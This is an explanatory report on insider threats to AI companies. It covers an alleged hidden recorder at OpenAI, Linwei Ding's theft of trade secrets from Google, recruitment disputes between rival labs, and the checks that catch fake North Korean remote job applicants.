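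The evidence at present best supports the idea that Alfozan acted for himself. Prosecutors named his own business prospects as a possible motive. A partner in a venture capital firm could profit from knowing which products OpenAI planned to release and which companies it wanted to work with. The recordings were on his own computer, the alleged research was on his wife's chatbot account, and the device carried an ordinary commercial brand. None of this required outside help, but an amateur working for a foreign government might use the same methods, and the government might prefer equipment that nobody could trace to it.

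The lack of any published instructions to Alfozan is stronger evidence against direction by a state. Prosecutors had read his WhatsApp messages and searched his computer, and they badly wanted to keep him in jail. A message asking for OpenAI's secrets would have been their best argument. They may be saving such evidence for another charge, or any instructions may have gone through a channel that investigators have not found. But each month without such evidence makes it less likely that a state directed him.

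A mixture is also possible. The royal family member may have wanted only to hire Alfozan, while Alfozan collected secrets on his own initiative to make himself more valuable in Riyadh. Saudi Arabia would then have benefited without asking for the secrets. To test this, investigators would need to know whether he ever offered the recordings to anybody and who else could open his Dropbox account.

### What vetting could have found

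A check on Alfozan's identity in 2025 would have found nothing wrong. He was who he said he was, he had the right to work in the United States, and his degrees and employers were real. His references would probably have been excellent, since his lawyers presented 46 letters of support after the FBI arrested him. According to Slashdot, the writers included former colleagues at Meta, ten people who had founded or led companies, and over a dozen engineers or engineering managers. Nobody has reported that he had a criminal record.

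The venture capital role is the only tie that an employer could have found without special powers, since the firm names its partners. The press reports do not say when Alfozan started in the role. If he already held it in July 2025, a search for his name might have found it, and OpenAI could have asked what the role involved and what obligations he had to the firm. If he started later, only a repeat check or a rule requiring staff to declare outside work would have revealed it.

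Even then, the role would have proved little. Many engineers in Silicon Valley advise or invest in start-ups, and Saudi investors put money into many technology companies. The sensible response would have been to talk to him and perhaps limit what he could see. OpenAI already barred him from the room where the recorder was found.

The more worrying details were private. No employer could have read his WhatsApp messages, and OpenAI would probably not have learned about his two Saudi bank accounts or his wife's plans to move. A government clearance investigation might have found the connection to the royal family if it already existed. But it would also have flagged many immigrants who have relatives and savings abroad, and acting on those ties alone would cast suspicion on foreign staff in general.

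Timing is the main limit. Fourteen months passed between the hiring and the discovery of the recorder. If Alfozan formed the intention in 2026, whether by himself or at somebody's suggestion, no question OpenAI asked in 2025 could have revealed it.

### What caught the device

OpenAI told Fortune that its technical surveillance countermeasures team, which looks for hidden microphones and similar devices, found the recorder while sweeping the conference room. Such physical searches matter because software that monitors laptops and file downloads would miss a recorder that saves sound to its own memory card and never connects to the company's network.

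The team found the device about two days after the alleged installation. OpenAI has not said how often it sweeps its rooms, so the quick discovery may reflect frequent sweeps or good luck. The sweeps do not appear to have stopped the earlier recordings that prosecutors describe. A sweep can find equipment left in a room, but it is little use against a person who carries a recorder in a pocket and takes it home.

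Camera footage then helped to identify a suspect. Many people walk past a conference room, but once OpenAI knew the installation date, investigators could look for someone who kept appearing near a room he had no authority to enter. Forlini also reports that OpenAI said it used its own AI models to understand the device and work out which employee had planted it. OpenAI has a commercial reason to make this claim and has not published how the models contributed.

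Footage shows that Alfozan got into the same conference room on 5 October. OpenAI said that, between the discovery and the arrest, it restricted his access to systems and to parts of the office, put him on leave and took back his equipment. Forlini calls his entry a continued breakdown in security. It may have been, but OpenAI was already working with the FBI on when to dismiss him, and investigators may have wanted to see who would come back for the device after it was removed. The dates of the restrictions would help to decide between these explanations, but OpenAI has not given them.

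The rule that kept Alfozan out of the room apparently did not stop whoever installed the recorder. A lock that opened only for named staff would have made the installation harder and left a record of everyone who entered, but it would not have stopped an executive, assistant or cleaner with access.

A workplace tool logged the alleged questions about meeting rooms, calendars and where leaders met, but the logs seem to have been useful only afterwards. An alert on such questions might have prompted someone to look sooner, though new staff and executive assistants ask them all the time. The chatbot requests were far more revealing, but they came from his wife's account, which an employer would not normally be able to see.

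Monitoring might have detected the alleged uploads to Dropbox if they came from a company laptop. Photographs are harder to detect because photographing a screen with a phone leaves no trace on the company's systems. Prosecutors described the uploads and photographs in late November, more than a month after the arrest, so the FBI probably found them while searching Alfozan's own devices and accounts.

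## Employees recruited by outsiders: Linwei Ding at Google

Alfozan's trial has not begun, and nobody has shown that the Saudi royal who offered him work also wanted OpenAI's secrets. In January 2026 a jury reached a verdict in a similar case at Google. The trial record covers how the software engineer Linwei Ding went from an ordinary job search to stealing trade secrets. Ding copied more than 1,000 confidential files while he was negotiating a job at one Chinese start-up and preparing to found another. He helped build the data centres where Google trains its Gemini models and did not work on model weights, so the case involves an employee of the company that owns a frontier lab, not one of the lab's researchers.

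### A genuine engineer and an ordinary recruiter

Ding earned his first degree in Dalian, China, and moved to California at 23. The Wire China reports that he earned a master's degree at the University of Southern California and worked for two American chip-design firms, Marvell and Cadence. Google hired him in 2019. A check on his identity, degrees and past jobs would have confirmed everything he said about himself. He probably had no plan to steal from Google at that point, since his first known contact with a recruiter in China came in August 2020, 15 months after he started, and the first known copying came 21 months after that.

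The recruiter, Julian Li, wrote to Ding on the messaging service WeChat and put him in touch with six Chinese companies between 2021 and early 2022. One turned him down for having too little experience in developing GPUs, the chips most companies use to train AI. Another thought his skills were too specific to Google's own systems. In April 2022 Li introduced Ding to Yuan Ye, the chairman of Rongshu, a young Beijing technology company that needed a chief technology officer. They spoke in May, and in June Rongshu offered Ding the job at 100,000 yuan a month, about $14,800, with a bonus and shares. He accepted.

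Ding made his first known upload on 21 May, about three weeks before the offer arrived. In the messages The Wire China quotes, neither Li nor Yuan asks him for files. But in August Yuan asked whether Ding knew about Moma, Google's internal website, and invited him to tell Rongshu's engineers about it. Ding suggested waiting until he was back in China. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding answered that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once a person had left the job.

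Ding is an imperfect example of a recruited insider because, although outsiders gave him a reason to make himself more valuable, the copying looks like his own idea. The trial judge, Vince Chhabria, wrote of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and his future company, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). A security team that watches only for spies would miss an employee who steals for his own gain.

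### How the files left Google

Ding copied text and screenshots from internal documents into the Notes app on his Google laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Drive account. The first batch held 129 files. By July 2022 he had uploaded nearly 600, and he continued at intervals until the following spring. In total he took 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The documents described Google's own AI chips, its GPU machines, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer.

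Google already had many of the defences that security advisers recommend. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) lists badge readers, cameras, logs of file transfers, and limits on who could open the most sensitive documents. Google also automatically restricted the network access of employees who travelled to China, and had an alert for an employee whose badge and account appeared in different places. This list may make Google's security look better than it was, because the law protects trade secrets only if their owner took reasonable measures to keep them secret, and prosecutors had to prove that Google did.

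Most of these defences stop people who lack permission to see a document, and Ding had permission. Google's upload-monitoring tool should still have caught the files when he uploaded them. Matt Linton of Google's security team testified that copying and pasting had removed the details the tool relied on, such as a document's author and its internal folder. The monitoring software also recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day, so staff could review only those it flagged. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official, told The Wire China that Google's work on insider threats was "horrific". That seems too harsh on Google for missing the copying, which would have fooled many companies, but fair about what happened in December 2023.

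### The start-up and the talent programme

Ding spent nearly five months in China from October 2022 and met investors there on Rongshu's behalf. After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, he and Yuan planned a supercomputer for training language models, but the investors they approached declined. Ding left Rongshu in April 2023 and founded his own company, Zhisuan ("smart computing"). He remained a Google employee throughout and did not tell Google about either company, although his contract forbade competing work.

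In May he applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment firm that trains and funds start-ups. The form asked for references, and Ding named a Google vice-president he had never met. Prosecutors said Ding had created the Gmail address he gave for the vice-president. An intern at MiraclePlus wrote to that address and got a reply offering a phone call instead of a video interview. The next day Ding downloaded a voice-changing program. Nobody has established whether the call took place. MiraclePlus accepted him. Its mistake was to contact the referee through details Ding had supplied.

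MiraclePlus invested in Ding's company in return for a 7 per cent stake. In November 2023 Ding appeared on stage at its event for investors in Beijing, where a slide described his company's plan to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform. He had also been courting organisations tied to the Chinese state. Ding wrote at the time that one state-owned group in Shanghai was ready to put in 10 million yuan if the head of MiraclePlus took part.

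Around the start of December he applied to a talent programme run by a district of Shanghai. Chinese authorities use such programmes to attract people who have worked in research or technology abroad, offering salaries, research money or laboratory space. The FBI has warned that they encourage theft. In his application, Ding promised to help China build world-class computing infrastructure. But he applied about seven months after his last upload from the main period of copying, so the programme is unlikely to have prompted the theft. It may have given him a reason to use the files he had already taken.

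### What Google missed, and the tip that exposed him

Google's first real chance to catch Ding came in early December, when its security staff noticed that he had uploaded 66 more files to a second personal account. Some contained information about employees, which suggested that he might be leaving and hoping to take colleagues with him. Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, called him by video on 8 December. Ding was in China, where it was one in the morning. Fuller testified that the room was very dark and that Ding seemed dishevelled.

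Ding said he was not looking for another job and had saved the files as evidence of his work. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and Fuller closed the case. The earlier uploads were still in Google's logs, and investigators found them three weeks later when they searched his full history. The company also did not notice that his laptop was in China while someone was using his badge to enter its offices in California. Ding had lent the badge to his intern, who scanned it on three days that month. She testified that colleagues often did this for each other after Google began requiring people to come to the office.

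Around 28 December, Google acted on a tip about the presentation in Beijing from an outsider whose identity is not public. Ding had returned to California and resigned two days earlier, and he had a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. Google suspended his access within about an hour of the tip. The next morning he entered the campus on a guest badge and deleted thousands of PDFs from his laptop before the company locked it remotely. Google went to the FBI on 5 January, and agents broke down his door the following day.

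Ding was unusually easy to catch because he needed publicity. An employee who quietly passes the same files to one buyer has no reason to appear on a stage, so the outside tip is poor evidence that Google's defences would have caught a professional. The call on 8 December is more useful as a lesson, because an employee who has just been caught moving files has a strong reason to lie about earlier transfers, and an investigator can check the logs instead of relying on the answer.

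### From fourteen convictions to seven

In January 2026 the jury took less than three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts, seven of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. His lawyers had argued that he was an entrepreneur who took notes. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) quotes one of them telling the jury that Ding never used the documents, transferred them or tried to sell them. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anybody or even opened them again after uploading them. But under the law on theft of trade secrets, it is enough to take a secret without permission, intending to benefit someone other than the owner and knowing that this will harm the owner, even if the secret is never used or sold.

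For the espionage counts, prosecutors also had to show that Ding had a foreign government in mind. Their evidence about Chinese state bodies dated from September to December 2023, but he had copied the files between May 2022 and spring 2023. To address this gap in time, prosecutors pointed out that he downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, when he was seeking state customers. Chhabria replied that they had not presented that download to the jury as a theft.

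On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts, but the theft convictions stand. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the ruling, in which Chhabria found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. By late 2023, Chhabria wrote, Ding had merely developed an intent "to make money off the Chinese government". The ruling overturned what an FBI official, in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, called the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage.

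Ding could have received ten years for each of them. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to a year in prison less one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Miller reports a fine of $2,500, while Business Today (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing against his conviction.

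On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three related investment entities, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or debt. The sanctions law covers anyone who benefits from a significant theft of trade secrets, so the department did not need to prove that a government was behind the theft. The sanctions on MiraclePlus are awkward because prosecutors had told the jury that Ding deceived the firm to get its money.

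### How a spy approaches someone who already has a job

Ding went looking for work, but intelligence officers often make the first approach. They can search LinkedIn for people as a recruiter would. In the first message, they usually tell the target that their experience is rare and that a client would pay to hear about it. They then offer a small paid task, such as a short report or an interview on a subject that seems harmless. The payment makes the relationship feel normal and leaves the target with something to hide from their employer. The officers start asking about secrets only after this.

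Dickson Yeo, a Singaporean doctoral student who pleaded guilty in an American court in 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of China, recruited people this way. He set up a fake consulting company, advertised jobs and received more than 400 CVs, most of them from American military and government staff with security clearances. He looked for people who were short of money or unhappy at work, and paid some of them to write reports that were supposedly for clients in Asia. The FBI arrested Yeo just after he flew back to the United States, where he planned to ask one of them, a US Army officer, for classified information.

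OpenAI's threat report of June 2025 described a similar operation, which it called "VAGue Focus". The operators, whom OpenAI linked to China, posed as journalists and geopolitical analysts and used a false organisation to offer experts paid interviews. They used ChatGPT to write fake profiles, translate messages into English and draft marketing material. That material claimed that they ran fake social media campaigns and recruited intelligence sources. Marketing material exaggerates, so these claims are better evidence of what the operators wanted to sell than of what they achieved. Their disguise was suited to approaching policy experts, not engineers.

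In November 2025 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, warned members of Parliament and their staff about two LinkedIn profiles that appeared to belong to headhunters. MI5 said the profiles were operated for China's Ministry of State Security. The British government said such approaches had also targeted economists, think-tank employees, consultants and officials. China's embassy in London called the accusation a fabrication.

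None of these operations is known to have approached anyone at an AI lab, but their method could easily be used there. Investors already pay engineers for hour-long conversations about their industry, arranged by specialist companies. A lab employee who receives such an offer has no simple way to tell whether the client is a hedge fund, a competitor or a government. The simplest protection is to require staff to get permission before accepting paid interviews, so that they do not have to judge the client themselves.

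### How many insiders joined in order to betray

Research suggests that most insiders decide to misuse their access after they are hired, as Ding seems to have done. In 2013 Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, which then advised organisations on security, published a study of more than 120 insider cases from the public and private sectors. Only 6 per cent involved someone who had deliberately infiltrated the organisation, and in 76 per cent the person acted on their own initiative after getting the job. These figures cover leaks and corruption as well as spying.

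Katherine Herbig and Martin Wiskoff's 2002 report for a US Defense Department research centre covered 150 Americans who spied, or tried to, between 1947 and 2001. Nearly two-thirds volunteered, and the rest were recruited. These figures are based on who made the first approach rather than when the spy first thought of spying, so they don't show what share took a job in order to spy. They suggest that a lab should worry about employees who look for a buyer as well as those a buyer approaches.

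Both studies count only people who were caught. A trained agent who joins under a real name is probably better at avoiding detection than an employee who acts on impulse, so the true share of placed insiders may be well above 6 per cent. Both samples are also old, and neither includes AI labs. Even so, vetting at hiring could deal with most of the problem at a lab only if the share of placed insiders there were much higher.

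### Rival companies as recruiters

Labs also recruit from each other, and some of their disputes involve files that employees allegedly took with them. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its chatbot, Grok. According to xAI, Li accepted a job at OpenAI, sold about $7 million of xAI shares and copied confidential files to a personal system shortly before resigning. xAI also claimed that he tried to hide the copying and later admitted to taking files. In early September Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor.

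Later that month xAI sued OpenAI too, accusing it of poaching several employees to obtain xAI's secrets. OpenAI replied that it had no interest in other labs' secrets and called the case harassment by Musk. Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because, in her view, it described misconduct by xAI's former employees but not by OpenAI. She allowed xAI to submit a new version. A rival may hire someone who stole files without having asked for them, and Rongshu's offer to Ding likewise does not show that it wanted Google's documents.

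Apple makes a stronger allegation about the recruiter in a lawsuit it filed in July 2026 against OpenAI, OpenAI's hardware subsidiary io Products and two former Apple employees, Tang Yew Tan and Chang Liu. The secrets at issue concern consumer devices, not AI models, but the case is unusual because a frontier lab is the alleged beneficiary. Apple says OpenAI has hired about 400 former Apple employees (Forlini, 2026, *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage*).

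Apple claims that Tan, now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, used job interviews to extract information. He allegedly mentioned internal project names to get Apple employees talking. According to JURIST's *Apple challenges OpenAI’s hardware push in trade-secret lawsuit* (2026), candidates were allegedly asked to bring prototypes and "Actual parts" to "show and tell" sessions. One candidate said they hadn't known such things could leave the office. Apple also alleges that Tan coached new recruits to hide where they were going so they could stay at Apple as long as possible.

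Apple says Liu, an electrical engineer, kept a work laptop after leaving in January 2026, found a flaw that still let him into its network storage and downloaded dozens of files. He is also accused of helping a friend at Apple, Yu-Ting "Alyssa" Peng, prepare for her OpenAI interview by telling her which confidential material to study. Peng got the job, and Apple has not sued her.

OpenAI responded in August with *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), a public statement that included private messages and emails. OpenAI denied having or wanting Apple's secrets and said that Tan had always told his team not to use other companies' confidential information. The messages show Liu's former colleagues at Apple repeatedly asking him for help with their work after he had left, until one of them called the exchange "highly irregular" and asked to be removed. This is a good explanation for some of his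 continued contact with Apple, but not for the alleged downloads or the requests for parts.

OpenAI also disputed Apple's claim that it had ignored a warning in February, pointing out that Apple's outside lawyer had confused two people's surnames. The emails show that this mix-up concerned the lawyer's second message. The first had reached OpenAI's general counsel under a subject line about former Apple employees keeping confidential information. OpenAI says Apple did not raise the lawsuit's specific allegations at that time.

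No court has decided whether Apple is right. Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports that in August Apple said it had reason to believe at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information. On 13 October Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI and the other defendants to hand over some evidence early, including the guides and scripts used to interview Apple candidates. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) explains that he refused an early request for all of OpenAI's research on metal finishes, power management and batteries. He also declined to choose between the two sides' forensic experts, who disagree about what Liu did with Apple's files. AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026) reports that a judge ordered OpenAI later that month to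 reveal more about its recruitment practices.

OpenAI has agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to have the devices of 14 employees copied for examination, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*. In October, OpenAI also told the court that a former employee had sent more than 100 confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts before returning to Apple. Apple says it could not find any such information.

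### Where changing jobs becomes theft

Most people who move between these companies do nothing wrong. California, where most of the American labs are based, does not enforce ordinary agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Engineers may take their skills and general experience to a rival, and the rival may offer them more money to move. Casey Boome, one of Ding's prosecutors, told the jury that it was no crime to leave Google, to start a company in China or to want China to succeed.

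Breaking an employment contract is not necessarily a crime. Ding's second job broke his agreement with Google, and he lied about it, but his lawyer was right to tell the jury that being a bad employee is legal. He committed theft when he took protected documents to benefit his own venture. A specific secret remains protected even if a person has memorised it, so Ding was too generous when he told Yuan that documents are confidential but knowledge is not. Many engineers understand the rule roughly as he did. A short training method that someone memorises at a lab and takes elsewhere could be a trade secret, though its owner would find the theft very hard to prove.

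Under the US federal trade secrets statute, a judge who restricts someone's new job must rely on evidence that they threaten to misuse secrets, not merely on what they know. When xAI asked for limits on Li's work, it could cite copied files and an alleged admission. A lab whose secrets had leaked only in conversation would have far less evidence.

Interviews are the hardest part to police. An employer has to ask candidates what they have worked on, and a good candidate wants to impress. Asking how someone approached a difficult problem is normal, but asking them to bring an unreleased component, as Apple alleges happened, would be an invitation to steal. A question that uses a rival's internal code name falls between the two, because it may prompt a candidate to reveal a secret without either person mentioning a document. The interview guides that Davila ordered OpenAI to produce may show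 what it told its interviewers to ask.

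## An applicant caught before hire, and what each check can detect

In June 2025 the security firm Nisos exposed a suspected North Korean operative who had applied to the firm for a remote job as a lead AI architect. The application led Nisos to the cell responsible for at least 166,893 other applications. No frontier lab was involved, but a lab could use the same method, which combined a search of public sources with a few well-chosen interview questions.

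The first clues were in the CV. According to Nisos' *From Red Flags to Laptop Farms*, the CV repeated phrases from the job advert word for word and claimed experience with tools in years before they existed. The email address was new and appeared in no known data breach, which is odd for someone with a decade of professional work. The phone number was an internet number, which a person can register from any country. Nisos then searched for the applicant's name and found three more CVs on different sites. Nisos' *Exposing a Fraudulent DPRK Candidate* (2026) reports that together they listed two universities, three Florida towns and many different employers. One account dated from May 2025 and had fewer than five connections. All the CVs seemed to draw on the real addresses of one Florida resident, whose identity was probably stolen.

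Nisos interviewed the applicant anyway. On a video call on 24 June, he often looked away from the camera. The interviewer claimed that Hurricane George had hit Florida in the past week and asked how it had affected his home, though the only storm Nisos had in mind dated from 1998. The applicant began his answer with "How can I say?" while looking at another screen. He did the same with other questions that a script could not cover, and Nisos concluded that he was waiting for a chatbot to respond. Nisos' *Hiring an Insider Threat…On Purpose* adds that when the interviewers asked him to show earlier work on screen, he said he had connection problems and ended the call.

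Nisos has given two accounts of his answer about the hurricane. In one he reported "minor rain and wind", and in the other he described damage and local disruption. In both he talked as if the storm had happened, though it had not, so the trap worked, but the details of his answer are unreliable.

Nisos pretended to offer him the job. It used canary tokens, which are hidden markers that send an alert when opened, and traced his connection to Astrill, a VPN service that North Korean workers often use. He then asked for the laptop to go to an address that matched neither the one on his CV nor the real Florida resident's. Nisos sent a specially prepared laptop, whose camera photographed a closet full of other devices. About 40 devices were on the same network, and about 20 of them belonged to the laptop farm. When Nisos cancelled the job and asked for the laptop back, he gave yet another address.

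Nisos investigates this kind of fraud, so it was much more alert than an ordinary recruiter. But any employer could have found the problems with the CV, phone number and delivery address by comparing them. A more careful operative could have avoided most of these mistakes by using an older email account, a less perfect CV and a matching address.

### Documents and faces

An ordinary background check looks into the name on the form without confirming that the applicant is that person, which is why KnowBe4's came back clear. A document check and a liveness check can partly close this gap. A document check tests whether an identity document looks genuine. In a liveness check, the candidate looks into a camera, and sometimes turns their head, while software assesses whether a real person is there and whether the face matches the document.

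Operatives can defeat the comparison by altering the photograph on the document. Nisos found that the cell also stripped its forged files of metadata that might have shown how they were made. A passport chip is much harder to fake, because it holds a copy of the photograph that the issuing government has digitally signed. But many American applicants have no passport, and employers cannot require the same document from every hire. Operatives can also attack the liveness check, using software that feeds altered video to the computer in place of the camera.

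A local helper who lends both a face and a genuine document will pass all of these checks. In Human Resources Director's *North Korean scammers are getting hired, then holding companies to ransom* (2026), New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre describes a large business that hired a North Korean as a remote IT contractor. The worker used fake identity documents and a New Zealand address, and a New Zealand citizen received and operated the company laptop. When the business discovered the fraud, the worker threatened to release commercially sensitive information. The business ended the contract and refused to pay.

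These checks take minutes and cost little per person, but the employer or its supplier then holds copies of passports and face scans, which are worth stealing. Honest people with worn documents or old photographs will sometimes fail. A lab can limit both problems by checking only the people it is about to hire. It should then compare the face again on the first day, because the person who starts may not be the person who was interviewed. Ben Jones of the technology firm Coder Trove told Human Resources Director that engineering managers assess the code, HR checks the paperwork and fraud teams watch the payments, but nobody is responsible for knowing who is logged in each day.

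### How well people and software spot altered video

Interviewers on a video call also check the candidate's face, whether they mean to or not. In *Fooled Twice*, Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra (2021) showed 210 participants 16 short clips each and asked which were deepfakes. The participants were right 57.6 per cent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 per cent. Neither a warning about the dangers of deepfakes nor a cash reward for accuracy improved their accuracy, and most overestimated their own ability. In *Human Performance in Detecting Deepfakes*, Diel and colleagues (2024) combined 56 papers with about 86,000 participants and found that people were right about 57 per cent of the time for video.

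Software has done better in some tests, but it is less reliable on fakes that differ from its training data. In Facebook's Deepfake Detection Challenge of 2020, 2,114 entrants submitted more than 35,000 detection models. The best score on the public test clips was about 83 per cent, but the winner scored only 65 per cent on 10,000 clips that no entrant had seen. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra and colleagues (2025) collected fakes that were circulating online in 2024. Leading open-source video detectors scored about half as well on these as on older tests. Commercial detectors did better, though not as well as trained forensic analysts.

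Interviewers might detect deepfakes best with software to advise them. *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-Informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2022) reports two online studies with 15,016 people. Ordinary viewers and the leading detection model were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. People who saw the model's prediction did better than either alone, but when the model was wrong, they often abandoned a correct answer.

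All these tests used recorded clips, so they are only a rough guide to a job interview. An interviewer has much longer to look and can ask the candidate to turn sideways or pass a hand in front of the face, which disrupts many filters. But the participants knew that some clips were fake, while a recruiter usually expects a real person. Fakes have also improved since 2024. An interviewer's feeling that a face looks odd justifies another check but is far too weak a reason to reject someone.

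### Online history and references

A search of a candidate's online history can expose a recently invented or stolen identity, but some clues are much stronger than others. A CV that repeats the advert proves little, because careers advisers recommend copying its wording and chatbots do so automatically. Someone who claims to have used a tool before it existed may just be exaggerating. But a person cannot have taken the same degree at two universities, so the CVs that conflicted on this point were probably the best evidence Nisos had before the interview.

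Operatives can defeat the search by preparing early. The security firm Group-IB found a network of invented or reused developer identities that shared GitHub repositories, email accounts and portfolio sites. The network dated back to at least 2021 and was still active in March 2026, so one of its identities might have a believable history of several years. Reuse can also expose the operatives, because an employer who searches for a candidate's code may find it under somebody else's name.

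A good search takes a skilled person some time, so most employers could run one only on candidates who reach the final stages. It can also count against honest people who have changed their name. Employment law limits vetting, particularly on nationality.

References are useful only if the employer finds the referee independently. Linwei Ding's investors in Beijing wrote to an address Ding had supplied, and the cell's operatives vouched for one another. A recruiter who calls the former employer's switchboard and asks for the referee would defeat both tricks. This takes perhaps an hour per candidate. It does not help if the candidate has stolen the identity of someone who really worked there, unless the referee also sees a photograph of the candidate or joins a video call with them. Many companies will confirm only dates of employment, and a candidate may reasonably ask a lab not to contact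 their present employer before making an offer.

A spy who applies under a real name has real references. These may reveal problems such as a second job or a disciplinary case, but a former colleague who liked the applicant has no reason to suspect anything.

### What a live interview can reveal

AI systems can now answer most programming questions, so a correct answer in a live technical interview is much weaker evidence that the candidate can do the work. Questions about the candidate's own past are more useful, especially when the interviewer keeps asking for detail. *Insider Threats Rise with North Korean AI Hiring Fraud Schemes* (Underhill, 2026) recommends a live demonstration of earlier work. Nisos' applicant, who claimed over ten years of experience but had no public portfolio, left the call rather than attempt one.

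The hurricane question worked for a different reason. Someone who lived in Florida would have known there was no storm that week. A chatbot that accepts the false premise will help the candidate describe the damage, though newer models are better at detecting false premises and might warn the candidate. An interviewer can easily invent a new question like this for each candidate, which makes it hard to prepare for.

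None of this works if the person on camera is a capable local helper, or if one member of the cell talks and another writes the code. The behaviour that interviewers treat as suspicious also has innocent causes. Nervous people look away from the camera. "How can I say?" is a natural phrase for someone thinking in another language, and many of the best AI researchers are not native English speakers.

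Some interviewers ask candidates to insult Kim Jong Un, North Korea's leader. Doing so is dangerous for a North Korean, whose colleagues may be listening. The trade publication Human Resources Director mentions a version in which the candidate has to call Kim a pig. Adam Meyers of the security firm CrowdStrike told a conference in 2025 that suspected operatives end the call at once if asked how fat Kim is.

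The question could catch only North Koreans, and not all of them. An American helper would answer it willingly, as would the freelancers from other countries whom some cells hire to attend interviews. The question is now well known, so a cell's managers could give their staff permission to answer. Some honest candidates would refuse because they find the request rude or think it is a trick. An interviewer who asked it only of people who looked or sounded Korean would be discriminating against them. The public evidence that it works consists mainly of interviewers' anecdotes, so a refusal should lead to another check, and a candidate who gives the insult should still go through the other checks.

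### Meeting in person and delivering the laptop

Meeting an applicant in person is the best single check against fake remote workers, because an operative in China or North Korea cannot easily attend a meeting in San Francisco. New Zealand's cyber security centre has urged employers to interview remote staff face to face. Operatives can still send a stand-in, and some Americans have sat in offices pretending to work. The employer should therefore use one visit to examine the identity document, compare the person with recordings or pictures from the earlier calls, and hold the technical interview, so that a stand-in would need both the right face and the right skills.

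A visit may cost an employer several hundred dollars or more in travel, but only for the few people it is about to hire. Labs that already bring research candidates to their offices would pay almost nothing extra. The cost is higher for applicants abroad, who may need a visa, and for remote support jobs where the employer never planned to meet anyone. A visit will not expose a trained spy with a genuine identity, who can attend in person.

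Checking where the laptop goes takes much less work. The cell Nisos watched routinely asked employers to ship equipment to addresses other than the homes its false identities listed. An employer will notice the mismatch if it compares the delivery address with the CV and the identity document. The check fails if the cell has changed the CV to match the laptop farm, or if the identity belongs to the person who runs the farm. It also flags people who have just moved or are staying with a relative. The centre also advised making new staff collect their equipment in person, which removes the need to judge the address. The employer should check the same identity document again at collection, since otherwise a helper could pick up the machine.

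### Limited access in the first weeks

Once someone has started work, a lab can limit what the new account can open and watch how the person uses it. At KnowBe4, a restricted area for newcomers protected the company's systems while its security team worked out what was happening. Limited access gives the lab time to notice an impostor, though it does not identify one. Underhill recommends delaying access, checking where devices are and blocking unauthorised remote-control tools.

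An operative can wait until the restrictions end. The North Koreans accused of stealing cryptocurrency in 2025 had worked for their employers for months, and Ding made his first known upload three years after joining Google. Blocking remote-control software does not stop the plug-in devices used to control many laptops in laptop farms. An employer might instead look for other companies' laptops on the same home network, as Nisos did, but scanning an honest employee's home network is intrusive.

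Limiting access hampers a lab more than it would most companies, because a researcher who cannot see the code or the results of earlier experiments can do little useful work. A payroll clerk or web developer can often start with far fewer permissions, and fake remote workers are more likely to get these jobs.

### How often a warning is right

Even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms if fraud is rare. Suppose 10,000 people apply, and a check flags 95 per cent of the fraudulent applicants and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the honest ones. How likely a flagged applicant is to be fraudulent depends on the base rate, the share of all applicants who are fraudulent.

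| Frauds among 10,000 applicants | Frauds flagged | Honest people flagged | Share of flagged people who are frauds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.75 | 200 | 2% |
| 200 | 190 | 196 | 49% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |

With five frauds, the employer has to examine about 205 people to find them. If each file takes an hour, that is roughly 43 hours per fraud. An employer who instead rejects everyone flagged turns away 200 honest people. With 5,000 frauds, almost everyone flagged is a fraud, but 250 frauds still get through.

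A second check on the flagged people helps a great deal. If it is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, it would leave about 4.5 frauds and 4 honest people in the first example, so just over half the remaining flags would be right. Real checks are rarely independent, though. A recent immigrant may have a short online history, referees who are hard to reach and an accent that bothers the interviewer, all because they grew up in another country. A document check followed by a meeting is therefore a better pair than two searches of the same person's online accounts.

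Endorsed, the start-up that told Fortune about fraud in remote IT applications, sells candidate-screening software. Its figures put the base rate close to the one in the last row. Gerut reports that the share of applications for remote IT jobs in the United States with patterns linked to North Korean schemes rose from 11 per cent in the third quarter of 2024 to 44 per cent a year later. Endorsed estimates 47 per cent for the latest quarter. The company has analysed more than 11 million applications. It also studied 175,000 from 2026 that it had rated medium or high risk, from employers with between three and more than 25,000 staff.

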